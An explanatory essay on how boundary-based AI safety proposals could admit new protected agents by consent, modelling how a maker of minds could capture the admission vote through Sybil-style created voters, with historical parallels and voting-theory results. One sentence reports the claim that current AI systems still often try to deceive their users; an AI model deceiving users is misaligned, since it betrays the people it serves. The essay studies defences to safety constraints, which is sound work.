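# Admitting new protected agents by consent: how created voters can capture the vote, and what can be done about it

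## What a set of protected agents is and why it needs an admission rule

A protected set is a list of agents whose boundaries an AI system must not violate. The idea comes from AI safety proposals, most of them published online since 2022, for specifying safety without first working out everything that people value. They require only that a powerful system leave certain agents' bodies and minds intact and under those agents' own control. This requirement has no definite meaning until someone decides who those agents are. The list will also need to grow, because people have children and engineers may one day build new minds. An admission rule is the procedure for adding agents to the list.

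### Boundaries as a safety constraint

The usual examples of a boundary are a cell's membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a yard and a national border. Writers on the subject also apply the word to minds, since a person filters the information that reaches her and decides how to interpret it.

The most careful definition comes from Andrew Critch, in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022). Critch, an AI safety researcher, divides the complete state of the world at each moment into four parts. V is the interior of a living system and E is its environment. Between them lie an active layer A, through which the system acts, and a passive layer P, through which it perceives. The boundary holds to the degree that the environment affects the interior only by way of perception. Critch calls the failure of this condition infiltration and measures it, at each step, as the conditional mutual information

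I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P),

where the primes mark the next moment. The quantity is zero when someone who already knows the system's interior, actions and perceptions could not predict its next move any better by looking at the environment too. A knife between the ribs raises it. An overheard remark does not, because the remark arrives through P. (Statisticians call a layer that separates two sets of variables in this way a Markov blanket, and much of the writing on boundaries uses that term.) Critch adds that the interior and boundary must together make decisions that keep the whole arrangement going, which is roughly what it means for the system to survive.

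Critch wants boundaries to be more basic than preferences. An observer can in principle detect a boundary by measuring flows of information, without a theory of what the creature inside wants, and Critch thinks this would make boundaries a good thing for very different agents to agree on. He also guesses that standard protocols for respecting boundaries tend to emerge wherever living systems form colonies. He calls this speculation, but suspects there is a theorem behind it.

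David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad and ran the Safeguarded AI programme at the British research agency ARIA, has a narrower goal. In the dialogue *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), he says he wants formal prohibitions on harming people, on disrespecting their autonomy and, at the most ambitious, on excluding them from cooperation. These prohibitions were part of a larger plan he set out in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022). The plan rests in part on the "deontic sufficiency hypothesis" that people can find a set of features of possible futures, simple enough for humans to understand, such that keeping all of them near zero makes existential safety very likely. Boundary violations were his leading candidate for those features.

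This is a deliberately narrow notion of safety, as davidad has openly acknowledged. In replies under the post *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, he judged that pouring concrete around an occupied house probably pierces the occupant's boundary, that destroying all her food sources almost surely does not, and that withholding a cure from her definitely does not. A commenter on *Protecting agent boundaries* (2024) pointed out that blocking the sun could wipe out humanity without piercing any boundary. davidad's answer is to add a few separate requirements, such as clean water and breathable air. He has also become less worried about the problem that the constraint was meant to contain. In *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (2026), he says that making AI systems behave well has turned out to be much easier than he had thought, though he grants that current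 systems still often try to deceive their users.

A constraint with no room for consent would forbid surgery. In davidad's example, a patient agrees to let a surgeon remove a tumour, but an overzealous protector of boundaries would prevent the operation and she could not overrule it. As a remedy, he looks to Critch's "boundary protocols", by which agents open their boundaries to one another. He says these would be strictly better than his own version if they worked, but he does not see how to fill in the mathematics. Critch describes two single-celled paramecia, Alex and Bailey, who open up to exchange DNA. The exchange crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it, because it follows Bailey's own decision rule. On this account, consent is a fact about how an agent's decision process ran, which raises a difficulty if someone else designed that process.

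### Why the constraint needs a list

Critch's definition picks out far too many boundaries to protect them all, including those of bacteria and of tumour cells, which surgeons destroy with everyone's approval. davidad agreed in the 2024 dialogue that the boundaries he cares about are those of moral patients (beings whose welfare counts for its own sake): humans first of all, to some degree animals and plants, and maybe nations and other institutions. *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* likewise proposes a minimal membrane for each moral patient that humanity values. The choice of whom to protect therefore comes from outside the mathematics of boundaries.

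A formula of davidad's makes this concrete. In tweets of August 2022, which the post *boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality* (2023) collects, he described a "night watchman": a single dominant AI system that secures a baseline of safety for its citizens and does nothing else. He defined its utility as a minimum over all citizens. Write S for the set of citizens, b for the degree to which someone has violated a citizen's boundaries, and r for the degree to which that citizen falls short of a basic share of natural resources, with both b and r at zero when all is well and negative otherwise. Then

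U = min over i in S of min(bᵢ, rᵢ).

Both outsiders and insiders have much at stake in who is admitted to S. An agent outside S does not appear in the formula, so the night watchman could destroy it, or let someone else do so, with no loss of utility unless a citizen suffered too. Within S, the score depends only on the worst-off citizen, so no benefit to the others can make up for an injury to one. Adding a term to a minimum can lower it but never raise it, so each new citizen makes the system's task harder or leaves it as hard as before.

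### Fixed and updated lists

The simplest list contains everyone alive on some date and never changes. davidad once said his favourite goal was to "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings". An engineer who took that phrase literally could implement it as a closed list, though davidad probably did not mean it that way. A closed list has the large advantage that nobody can pack it with new members later, but it fails in at least three cases.

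The system has no duty towards a child born the day after the list closes, though it protects her parents. In a little over a century everybody on the list will be dead and the constraint will forbid nothing. Replacing the names with a description, such as "every living human being", would let the list update itself, but someone must then say when a new human being begins. A commenter on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* asks when a fetus or baby gets its own boundary, and doubts that a single compelling rule covers such cases. In the 2026 dialogue davidad gives abortion almost no moral weight in the first few weeks of pregnancy and extremely severe weight once the fetus could survive outside the womb. The other participant rejects survival as the dividing line, since babies cannot look after themselves either. They disagree about timing, but both would eventually put the child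 on the list.

A copy of a person is a harder case. Suppose someone scans a woman's brain and runs it on a computer, and the result thinks and remembers as she does. The list has one name on it, but both she and the copy can now claim it. By Critch's measure they are two systems, because each has its own interior and its own perceptions, and they will drift apart as they live through different days. But Critch also discusses functional decision theory, under which an agent treats every part of the world that runs the same function as itself. On that view, the woman and her copy would count as one for as long as they stayed the same. Critch does not think the theory settles where boundaries go; it moves the question from physical space to a space of possible algorithms. The description "every living human being" does not help much either, because the dispute is over whether the copy is a living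 human being. The answer determines whether deleting her is a killing.

Engineers can also build minds from scratch, which are neither born nor copied from an existing mind. davidad did not rule them out when he wrote that the night watchman's citizens "may include humans & AIs". A closed list would leave every such mind permanently unprotected, however much it could suffer. That can also hurt people on the list. A commenter on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* imagines Bob, who wants to hurt Steve and knows him well. Bob creates minds that Steve would care about and torments them without telling Steve. Nothing has crossed Steve's boundary, so if the list closed before those minds existed, the system has no grounds for stopping Bob. Admitting every built mind automatically would stop him, but it would let anyone with enough computers enlarge the protected set at will.

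Eric Neyman encounters the same difficulty with states instead of persons in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025). His night watchman is a superintelligent AI system (an "ASI") that keeps the peace between countries, and its duties can change only if the major powers agree. Neyman warns against naming the United States and China as those powers, because they may no longer matter in a century and being named would keep them important anyway. He also imagines a treaty of 1700 that gave away most of the galaxy, and would call it illegitimate partly because the great powers of 1700 do not represent people born later. Both points are reasons not to freeze a list of agents when a system starts work.

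### Admission by consent

Someone or something has to decide how the list is updated. The designers could write down a criterion in advance, which again requires them to decide which beings matter. They could appoint an authority. Neyman suggests a group of humans, AIs, or humans with AI help to resolve ambiguities in his night watchman's duties, but admits that this leaves open how to appoint the group. Or the designers could let the agents already on the list decide. Under admission by consent, a candidate joins when enough members agree, where "enough" might mean all of them, a majority, or a few who are willing to vouch for the candidate.

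This last method is attractive because people need to agree on so little to use it. Philosophers have no accepted test for which beings have morally important experiences, and in the exchange about fetuses, two thoughtful people disagree about one of the most familiar cases. Members can vote without such a test or a theory to justify their choice. One may support a candidate because she believes it can feel pain, another because it is a copy of his late wife, and a third because she does business with it. If they all vote yes, the candidate is admitted.

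Consent also gives members a say in a change that burdens them. In davidad's formula, a new citizen brings a claim to basic resources and another set of boundaries for the system to work around. If outsiders could impose these burdens freely, membership would be worth less to existing members.

The weakness of this method is that a vote shows whether members accept a candidate, not whether the candidate deserves protection. Members might reject a mind that suffers because it is strange or expensive to protect, and the candidate has no vote. They might also admit a charming program that feels nothing. Consent can't produce the founding list either, because there are no members yet to give it. Admission by consent is best seen as a way to extend a list that people already find tolerable, without first settling the moral question of who deserves protection.

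None of these proposals specifies such a vote. In davidad's architecture, human stakeholders review a proposed policy for the AI system and vote, perhaps by weighted majority, on whether it is ready to deploy, but the plan takes the stakeholders as given. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), which aimed to collect every post linking boundaries with AI safety, quotes no admission procedure either. A designer who wants one has no example to copy in this literature and has to borrow from fields where groups have long had to decide whom to let in, mainly computer security, online communities and the theory of voting.

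### Protection and the vote

Membership can bring protection, which means that the system must not violate the member's boundary, and a vote, which means that the member helps decide on later candidates. Most countries already separate the two. For example, six-year-olds and foreign tourists have the full protection of the law against assault but cannot vote.

A protected agent without a vote would still control its own boundary. For example, it could agree to surgery or refuse it. It would lack only a say in who else joins.

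Let S be the protected set, as before, and let M be the members of S who may vote on candidates. When M approves a newcomer, S grows by one. If newcomers get protection alone, M stays the same, and a mistaken admission does limited damage because the system only spends effort on something that did not need it. If newcomers also get a vote, M grows too, and one mistaken admission can lead to others, because the agent that should not have been admitted helps choose who is admitted next.

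This suggests requiring less evidence to grant protection than to grant a vote. A mind wrongly left unprotected may suffer or die, while making it wait for a vote does it much less harm. The drawback is that members without a vote depend on the goodwill of others, and the voting body slowly dies out unless some newcomers are given the vote.

Even if new agents are protected but can't vote, people still have a reason to cheat to get them admitted. In the night watchman's formula every citizen has a claim to resources, so a person who gets a thousand minds admitted secures a thousand claims, which they may be able to direct. And since the score depends on the worst-off citizen, a single admitted mind with extravagant needs could take up the system's whole effort, even without a vote. davidad's tweets do not discuss this, but a designer could reduce the problem by capping what each citizen may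 claim.

### False identities and created minds

The most obvious attack is what computer scientists call a Sybil attack, in which one party runs many identities that pass for separate parties and so gains influence that a single participant should not have. The name comes from *Sybil*, Flora Rheta Schreiber's book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities. Brian Zill of Microsoft Research suggested it, and his colleague John Douceur made it standard with a 2002 paper. Douceur argued that a network can hardly keep such attackers out without a central authority to certify identities. Sybil attacks are common in practice. On Tor, an anonymity network that runs on volunteers' servers, a single operator controlled more than 900 servers at some point between 2017 and 2021, apparently to unmask users. Online communities call the fake identities in small-scale attacks sockpuppets.

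How vulnerable a system is to capture by created voters depends largely on how easily new identities can be created, whether it accepts strangers no trusted member vouches for, and whether it treats every identity alike. An admission vote that counts every member equally is vulnerable on the last point from the start.

A classical Sybil, however, is a false identity. If one person holds ten accounts, a good enough investigation could show it, and deleting nine of them would wrong nobody. Suppose instead that a man who can build minds makes ten. Each has its own memories and perceptions, each has a boundary in Critch's sense, and perhaps each can suffer. He has also shaped them all to favour whichever candidates he puts forward. An investigator would find ten persons, none of them lying about who they are, yet their maker has as much power over the vote as if he had registered ten false names.

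Deleting the surplus could now mean killing nine beings who have done nothing wrong. If protection comes with the vote, the members must either deny protection to minds that may well deserve it or give the minds' maker ten votes. If the two are separate, the members can protect all ten minds and withhold the votes until they know whose will those votes would express. They cannot learn that from a test that proves a mind is real and distinct.

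The line between a created voter and an ordinary new citizen is somewhat blurry. Parents also make new people and shape how they think, and many children grow up to vote as their parents do. People don't usually call this an attack on democracy, partly because a child takes nearly two decades to reach voting age and may well disagree with her parents by then. Someone who builds minds on computers might face neither the delay nor the risk of disagreement.

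## How an admission vote is captured

An attacker who builds ten minds to favour his candidates may gain far more than ten votes, because those ten can help admit the next hundred. Controlled members are those who vote as the attacker wants, whether he created or recruited them. The vote is captured when controlled members can admit candidates without the support of any independent member. Independent members may still vote honestly, but their votes no longer affect who joins.

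### The argument

Capture follows from five premises. Each describes either an ordinary feature of a simple vote or something that would be true if people could build minds easily.

1. Admission depends only on how many members say yes.
2. Each newcomer gains a vote equal to everyone else's.
3. Candidates are cheap to create, and their creator can shape how they will vote.
4. The admission rule does not distinguish a created voter from an independent agent.
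5. Independent members can be mistaken or persuaded, often enough that their yes votes and the controlled ones together sometimes reach the required number.

Because candidates are easy to create, a creator can put forward as many as it likes, and the procedure doesn't screen them out. Independent members approve some of them. Those newcomers then vote for the creator's next candidate, so that candidate needs fewer independent votes than the last one did. The number of created voters can grow without limit, while the attack adds no independent members, so after enough rounds the creator needs no independent votes.

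An admission vote can be captured without anyone lying. The created minds may sincerely prefer their maker's candidates, and the independent members who approve them may be right that they deserve protection. If those members are mistaken, it is about how the newcomers will vote.

Since the premises together lead to capture, a defence has to make at least one of them false. If members must vouch for candidates, admission depends on who says yes as well as how many do. If copies share their ancestor's vote, newcomers do not all gain equal votes. Fees stop candidates from being cheap, and growth caps stop them from being unlimited. Tests of whether a candidate is a separate person are meant to distinguish created voters from independent ones, but they catch only the created voters that are false identities. A higher threshold makes it less likely that enough members will err on the same candidate,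 and checks on members' consent are meant to make individual errors rarer.

Most of these measures weaken a premise without refuting it. For instance, a fee makes each candidate more expensive, but a rich attacker can still pay it. Whether a measure weakens its premise enough to prevent capture depends on the numbers.

### A worked example

The following example is an original illustration with round numbers, and it describes no real system. A set has n members, of whom the attacker controls k. A candidate joins if at least a share q of the members approve. Controlled members always approve the attacker's candidates, and each independent member approves one with probability p. The expected number of yes votes is k + p(n − k), so a candidate passes in expectation when

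k + p(n − k) ≥ qn.

Solving for the attacker's share of the membership gives

k/n ≥ (q − p)/(1 − p).

Let n = 1,000, q = 1/2 and p = 0.3. The right-hand side is then 0.2/0.7, or two-sevenths, and the attacker needs 286 members, not the 501 of an outright majority. About 214 of the 714 independent members supply the rest. The number needed falls faster and faster as independent members become easier to win over:

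| Chance that an independent member approves (p) | Controlled members needed out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 500 |
| 0.1 | 445 |
| 0.2 | 375 |
| 0.3 | 286 |
| 0.4 | 167 |
| 0.5 | 0 |

In the last row the attacker needs no members of its own, because independent members admit its candidates about half the time unaided. An attacker can therefore either add controlled members or raise p by persuasion, so a designer needs to guard against both.

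An attacker who controls 286 of 1,000 members has roughly an even chance of getting each candidate admitted. Each admission improves the odds for the next candidate, because a new controlled member adds one certain yes vote but raises the number required by only half a vote. The attacker therefore needs half a vote less from the independent members. After 40 admissions, a candidate passes about 95% of the time. After 428, the attacker controls 714 of 1,428 members, exactly half, and has captured the vote.

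The attacker can also keep others out well before that. Suppose its 286 members vote against every candidate it did not create. Such a candidate then needs yes votes from 500 of the 714 independent members, or 70%. The independent members therefore need a supermajority among themselves to admit their own candidates, though they still think a simple majority is enough.

This matters because honest newcomers, such as other people's children and creations, would dilute the attacker's share. The calculation so far has assumed that nobody else joins. If others do join, the attacker must supply two of every seven newcomers to stay at two-sevenths. That is hard if candidates take years to raise, but easy if the attacker can produce a thousand in an afternoon and block most other candidates.

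### Trying again

An attacker with fewer than 286 members can still succeed by proposing many candidates. Suppose it controls 250 of the 1,000 members. Each candidate can expect 475 yes votes, 250 from controlled members and 225 from the other 750, which is 25 too few. But the number of yes votes from the other 750 varies from one candidate to the next. If those members judge independently, the standard deviation is √(750 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 12.5. A candidate therefore needs to exceed the expected vote by about two standard deviations, and by the normal approximation about 1 in 40 will.

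A person who failed an admission vote might give up or have to wait a year. A creator can simply submit another candidate, since a rejection loses it only the resources used to make the last one. Under a simple rule admission is permanent, so the creator's successes accumulate and later rejections don't undo them.

Under the same approximation, the attacker needs about 535 submissions to get 50 candidates admitted. It then controls 300 of 1,050 members, which is two-sevenths again, and its average candidate now passes. About 465 more submissions bring it to 750 of 1,500 members. An attacker that starts with a quarter of the votes therefore needs about a thousand submissions, half of them successful, to capture the vote.

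An attacker can rely on this kind of luck only if it already controls many members. With 200 controlled members instead of 250, each candidate's chance drops to a few in a million, and with none it is negligible. The attacker therefore has to get its first couple of hundred votes some other way, perhaps by recruiting existing members or by getting its creations onto the founding list before anyone is looking for them. Because the chance drops so steeply, holding an attacker to a fifth of the votes instead of a quarter protects the vote much more than the difference between those shares suggests.

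A candidate's chance of passing also depends on the size of the set. With a quarter of the members still controlled and p still at 0.3, about three candidates in ten pass in a set of 100. In a set of 10,000, fewer than one in a billion do, because chance deviations become smaller relative to the total as the set grows. This alone does not show that repeated submission poses little risk to a large protected set.

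That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that members judge independently, which they probably would not. They read the same news, consult the same experts and find the same sorts of creature appealing. Suppose average approval is still 30%, but varies between candidates with a standard deviation of five percentage points because some are more likeable than others. The chance of passing is then about one in four, and it is the same in the set of 1,000 as in the set of 10,000 because adding members does not average out the errors they share.

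Another kind of correlation helps the defenders. If the same 225 independent members approve every candidate of a given type and the rest always refuse, resubmitting that type achieves nothing. The attacker has to vary its candidates until it finds a type that 250 members will approve. Failed votes may help it do so, because it can learn from each one which features won support. The simple model leaves out these effects, so its figure of 1 in 40 is best treated as an illustration that an attacker can eventually win even if its average candidate falls short.

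### The twelve peers of 1711–12

People were creating voters to win votes long before anyone tried to build minds. In December 1711 the ministry of Robert Harley, Earl of Oxford, was in trouble in the House of Lords, where the Whig opposition was fighting its attempt to negotiate Britain's exit from the War of the Spanish Succession. According to the historian Eagles (2018), in *By God my Lord, if you can bear this*, Oxford could not rely on the bishops or the Scottish peers, and he struggled to rally even the poor lords who received government pensions in return for their votes. So he asked Queen Anne to create a dozen new peers, and she reluctantly agreed.

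Jonathan Swift, a friend of the ministry, recorded the counting daily in his *Journal to Stella* (available on Project Gutenberg). On 27 December he wrote that Oxford was trying to find a majority for the following Wednesday, when the Lords would sit again. On the 28th he reported talk of eight new lords. On the morning of the 29th he wrote that two peers' sons had been promoted, "but we shall want more", and by that night the number had reached twelve, "to have a majority". Persuasion continued too, and on the 30th Swift spent three hours trying to win over Lord Radnor. In the terms of the worked example, the ministry was working on both k and p at once.

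British History Online's *House of Lords Journal Volume 19* gives four different dates for the documents that admitted the twelve peers: a writ of summons of 28 December, another of 29 December, a patent of 31 December and nine patents of 1 January 1712. Later accounts often compress these events, as when Sir Richard Steele, an essayist and MP, told the Commons in 1719 that the Crown had made twelve peers in one day. The two writs went to heirs whom the Queen called up early in their fathers' baronies, so only ten of the twelve received new peerages. All twelve still added a vote. For example, the Earl of Northampton and his son, now Lord Compton, both appear on the attendance list for 2 January.

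On that day the twelve took their seats, and the House debated a message from the Queen asking it to adjourn until the 14th. The ministry won. The Journal records no count, so it does not show whether the newcomers were decisive. It does list about 120 lords as present. If all of them voted, and leaving proxies aside, the ministry needed 49 of the other 108 votes with the twelve on its side, instead of the 55 it would have needed without them.

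The new peers had the same vote as every other peer, and their creator chose them for how they would vote. Lord Wharton, a Whig, asked whether they would speak one by one or through a foreman, as a jury does. But the case differs from the model in two ways. Existing peers did not elect new ones, so Oxford had to persuade only the queen. And the twelve new peers voted on the war, not on further admissions, so admitting them did not make it easier to admit more.

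Suitable candidates were also hard to find. They needed wealth or noble connections to be respectable, and Samuel Masham, the least impressive of them, got his title only because someone else had turned one down. Eagles remarks that it was also uncertain whether Oxford could keep the new peers' loyalty. Steele considered this a natural check on royal power. In his speech, printed in British History Online's *First Parliament of George I*, he said that a king who makes peers makes "perpetual Opponents of his Will and Power, if they shall think fit". A hereditary peer could defy the Crown without risking his seat. An engineer who shapes a mind's preferences before it votes may not have to worry about such defiance.

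Later governments found they could get the same result without creating anyone. In *Changing the House of Lords*, the historian Jeremy Black notes that creating peers, or threatening to, helped to secure both the peace of 1713 and the Reform Act of 1832. The threat worked again in 1911, when the Lords were resisting a bill to limit their powers. Journal of Liberal History's *England Objects to the Treaty of Versailles, June 1, 1919*, a page of political anniversaries, records that on 20 July the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, told the Conservative leaders that the King had agreed to create enough Liberal peers to pass the bill. It became law that year without them. Members who know that an opponent can create enough voters to outvote them have a reason to give way early, so the ability to create voters can raise p before any are created.

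### The cap that failed

The Whigs, back in power under George I, tried to stop anyone from doing this again. On 28 February 1719 the Duke of Somerset proposed in the Lords to limit the size of the peerage. According to Scriptorium's *Account of the Peerage Bill*, his reason was the danger of creating many peers at once "to serve a present purpose", as had happened in the previous reign. Under the terms described in Jones's *Peerage Bill*, the king could create six more peerages, royal princes aside, and after that could only replace titles that died out. Twenty-five hereditary Scottish peers would take the place of the sixteen elected by the Scottish nobility. The ministers also had other motives, including protecting themselves from impeachment if the Prince of Wales, who opposed them, became king.

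The first attempt lapsed. The Lords easily passed a second bill that autumn, but the Commons rejected it by 269 votes to 177 after an eight-hour debate. The modern edition of Steele's speech dates the vote to 8 December, while the parliamentary history printed in 1742 gives 7 December.

Capture depends on a plentiful supply of candidates who are easy to create, and a cap limits that supply. The debate is still useful because the bill's opponents noticed how much depends on who is already a member when the cap takes effect. Steele asked why a bill against making peers for the occasion should begin by making so many, counting twenty-five Scots and eight English. He paraphrased its promoters as asking to make a great many this once, on the promise that they would then need no more. Even with the lower English figure of six, the bill allowed for fifteen additional seats, nine Scottish and six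 English, which is more than Oxford had filled.

Robert Walpole, who led the opposition to the bill, accused Lord Stanhope, one of its promoters, of wanting to "shut up the Door after him". Stanhope had recently moved up from the Commons. Similarly, an attacker who already has voters inside a protected set would like a cap because it would keep independent newcomers from diluting those voters' share.

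Steele also argued that if the number of peers could not change, the most powerful would come to direct the rest, and nobody outside could correct them. Hampden, a member who supported the bill, replied that a cap would weaken the peers by cutting off the wealth that rich commoners brought with them. Both claims remain guesses, because the bill failed. Steele's is more relevant to an admission vote, because new independent members are one of the few things that can undo a partial capture.

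The bill failed partly because the people it would have shut out had votes in the Commons. Sir John Packington told the House that he did not want to be a lord, but that he had a son who might. Candidates for a protected set usually have no vote, so they could not vote down a proposal by its members to close the list.

### Splitting land to make electors

The closest historical match to easily created voters is in elections to the House of Commons. For centuries a man could vote in a county only if he held property there. A landowner could gain votes by dividing an estate into small parcels and putting each in the name of a different person, who could then register as an elector. Contemporaries called these men "faggot voters". The word originally meant a bundle of firewood, and had also come to mean civilians added to an army's roll to make up the numbers.

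The earliest known cases date from the 1620s. In the 1690s Parliament banned subdividing property to create votes, but eighteenth-century landowners still transferred freeholds to friends or employees just before an election and took them back straight afterwards. The new voters did not have to live in the constituency. Members of the old trade guilds elected the sheriffs of the City of London, and in 1888 one MP complained that anybody with £12 could acquire a vote there. He proposed restricting the vote to men with business in the City, but lost.

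Three of the premises hold here almost exactly: the electors' votes were equal, a landowner could create new electors for little more than a lawyer's fee, and the created electors looked like everyone else on paper because their titles were legally genuine. An official who checked the register for false names would have found none. The created electors differed from the others in who really benefited from the land, which is harder to establish than who holds the deed. Built minds that are real and distinct pose the same difficulty.

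Electors voted in public, and many of those a landowner had created were his employees, so he could see how they voted and punish them for it. A secret ballot removes that control, because a man who accepts land in return for promising his vote can then vote as he pleases. It would do little about a mind whose maker has shaped what it wants, because that mind needs no supervision to vote as its maker intended.

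Admission also depended on a property test, not the consent of existing electors, so a landowner had nobody to persuade and could not fail by chance. The new electors could influence whether others were admitted only by electing members of Parliament, who made the laws on who could vote. This gave landowners at most a slow and indirect way to protect the practice. Parliament prohibited it in boroughs in 1867 and in counties in 1884, but let men already registered this way keep their votes until they died.

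## Choosing how many votes admit a newcomer

The designer of an admission vote can require approval from a fixed number of members, such as five, from a share, such as two-thirds, or from everyone. Requiring more votes makes it harder for an attacker to get its candidates in, but easier for an attacker who already controls some members to keep everyone else out. Once the attacker controls a third of the votes, no threshold prevents it from doing both.

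### A fixed number of sponsors

A fixed number is the weakest choice. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur showed why with four short lemmas about computer networks. His participants know each other only through messages. Some follow the rules, while others, called faulty, may do anything their resources allow. Each participant presents one or more identities, and an honest participant must decide which to accept. Douceur makes defense easier by assuming that every honest message arrives and nobody can jam the network. An attack that succeeds under these conditions should also succeed where messages can be lost or blocked.

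Without a trusted authority, an honest participant can either test an identity directly or rely on identities it has already accepted to vouch for it. A direct test demands work that one participant could not do for two identities at once, such as replying within a short time, storing a lot of data or solving a computational puzzle. By Lemma 1, a participant with ρ times the resources of the weakest legitimate one can pass under ρ identities, rounded down. By Lemma 2, if the tests happen at different times, a single participant can pass under any number of identities, because it can reuse its resources for each test.

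Lemma 2 has an odd consequence for built minds. Suppose members admit a mind after checking that it has a computer to itself. Its maker could then pause that mind, load a second one onto the same computer and ask for another check.

Lemma 3 is the closest to an admission vote. Suppose an honest participant accepts any identity that q accepted identities vouch for. A group F of faulty participants can then introduce as many identities as it likes if either

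- F has at least q members, or
- F's combined resources equal those of q + |F| of the weakest participants.

In either case the group can pass the direct tests under q identities. (The extra |F| in the second condition allows for the rounding down in Lemma 1.) Those q identities can then vouch for any number of counterfeits, because vouching uses nothing up. If q is five, this takes five colluders, or one attacker with six times the minimum resources.

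By Lemma 4, if honest participants test newcomers at different times, even the weakest attacker can split them into groups of q and get each group to vouch for a different identity. With 1,000 honest participants and q = 5, the attacker gets 200 identities. This problem doesn't arise when all members vote on the same public list of candidates.

A rule that asks for a fixed number of yes votes has the problem in Lemma 3. If five votes are enough, five colluders can admit a newcomer to a set of 1,000, where they are half a percent of the members. As the set grows, five colluders remain enough, and the set is more likely to contain them. Douceur concludes that the required number of vouchers must exceed the number of faulty participants in the system, which he considers unrealistic for a large network.

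Requiring a share of the votes works better than requiring a fixed number, because the number of votes needed grows with the set of voters. But a share threshold is useful only if the attackers never reach it. If they hold two-thirds of the votes under a two-thirds rule, they can admit another of their candidates without anyone else's support, which increases their share.

The one exception is a trusted central authority that certifies identities. Douceur warns that some systems rely on such an authority implicitly. For example, a storage network that identifies computers by their internet addresses depends on whoever assigns those addresses, and a change in how they do so could ruin the network's security. Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, still describes Sybil attacks as impossible to prevent without a central authority, except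 under unrealistic assumptions.

The exception helps less for a protected set. Built minds can be real and distinct, so an authority would have to certify that their maker does not dictate their votes, which is much harder to know.

### Why counting fails when votes are free

A designer could look for a voting rule that makes extra votes useless instead of trying to keep them out. Researchers call a rule false-name-proof if no voter ever benefits from casting additional votes. *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) adds two more requirements. Participation means that no voter ever does better by not voting, and neutrality means that the rule treats all alternatives alike.

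Majority rule fails if voters can create extra identities. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) gives an example in which one voter prefers A and two prefer B. The first voter creates two extra identities and votes for A three times, so A wins by three votes to two.

The problem extends well beyond majority rule, as a short argument in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) shows. Suppose a voter casts a second ballot identical to her first. If the rule is false-name-proof, the second ballot can't give her a better result. If the rule also satisfies participation, the second ballot can't give her a worse one, because then a person with the same preferences who cast it would have done better to stay at home. If she is never indifferent between two different results, the result must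 therefore stay the same. This holds for any number of duplicates, so under a rule that meets both requirements, the result can depend on which ballots people cast but not on how many people cast each one.

Randomized voting rules help only a little. For two alternatives, Conitzer and Yokoo describe a rule that picks the one all voters prefer and flips a fair coin if they disagree. Nobody gains from casting extra votes, because a single vote for A is enough to force the coin flip and further votes for A change nothing. But if 100 voters prefer A and one prefers B, A wins only half the time. Conitzer proved that neutral rules can do essentially no better. With more than two alternatives, the best neutral rule draws two at random, ignoring the votes, and applies the coin-flip rule to that pair.

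This would be a bad way to admit members, because a candidate with one supporter and 999 opponents would get in half the time, and the candidate's creator could resubmit it after losing a coin flip. Neutrality is the wrong requirement because admission has a natural default, which is to leave the list unchanged.

Without neutrality or coin flips, few options remain. A sensible rule admits a candidate if every member votes yes and refuses if every member votes no. Since the rule can't count, it must treat every disagreement the same way, whether the split is 999 to 1 or 1 to 999. So either one yes vote is enough to admit a candidate, or one no vote is enough to refuse it. Bonifacio and Fioravanti cite a matching result for elections that choose several candidates at once, if no voter's opinion of one candidate depends on who else gets in.

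If one yes vote is enough, a single controlled member can admit any number of others. Therefore, when extra votes take no resources to obtain, unanimity is the only one of these rules worth considering.

However, members' opinions of a candidate may well depend on who else gets in. Bonifacio and Fioravanti give the example of a hiring committee that would gladly hire either of two professors but expects chaos if it hires both. They consider rules that can select any combination of candidates, treat candidates equally, and require voters to name only their favourite combination. If voters may hold any opinions about combinations, no such rule is both false-name-proof and satisfies participation. This problem could easily arise with created voters, since a member might welcome any one of a maker's hundred minds but dread admitting them all. But the theorem is about choosing a whole set in one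 vote. Members who vote on one candidate at a time can see how many of the maker's minds are already in and refuse the next.

### What a price on extra votes buys

These results assume that extra votes cost nothing. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, gave each voter one free vote and charged c for each extra one, where winning is worth 1. They then looked for the rule that follows the voters' preferences most closely without making extra votes worthwhile. When both alternatives have some support, and A leads B by d votes, their rule picks A with probability

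min(1, 1/2 + c·d).

An extra vote then raises the chance of winning by at most c, which is no more than the vote costs. With c = 0.15, an option leading 5 to 3 wins 80% of the time, and one leading by four or more votes always wins. As the number of voters grows, the chance that the rule picks the majority's choice approaches 1, because very close votes become rare.

That is a large improvement, but it depends on c, the price of a vote divided by the value of winning. Capturing an admission vote could be worth a great deal, since each success helps bring about the next, so c could be small. If c is 0.001, the leader needs a margin of 500 votes to be certain of winning.

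Voters can also gain by agreeing to cast extra votes together. Suppose c is 0.15 and the vote is tied at 2 to 2. If A's two supporters each cast one extra vote, A's chance rises from 50% to 80%. Each supporter gains 0.30, which is more than c. Wagman and Conitzer found the best rule that removes this incentive too, but it responds much less to the vote count. A lead of 5 to 3 now wins only about 59% of the time. With c = 0.1 and each alternative supported by between a third and two-thirds of voters, the rule goes against the majority at least 40% of the time in a very large electorate.

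The coalition result probably matters more for created voters, because they all want the same candidates admitted and their maker can pay for everything. A price can slow such a group down, but it cannot make vote counts trustworthy again on its own.

All of this theory treats extra votes as worthless duplicates, but some may belong to real minds. A rule that doesn't depend on the number of votes can't reflect how many such minds there are. Prost mentions a related proof by Cheng and Friedman that no reputation score can be Sybil-proof if it treats all participants symmetrically, though some asymmetric scores can be. This suggests it may help to consider who approves a candidate as well as how many do.

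### Unanimity

Unanimity protects the set against unwanted newcomers more completely than any other threshold, because one independent member can block a candidate no matter how many created voters vote yes. An attacker who controlled 999 of 1,000 members would still fail to admit a candidate if the last member refused.

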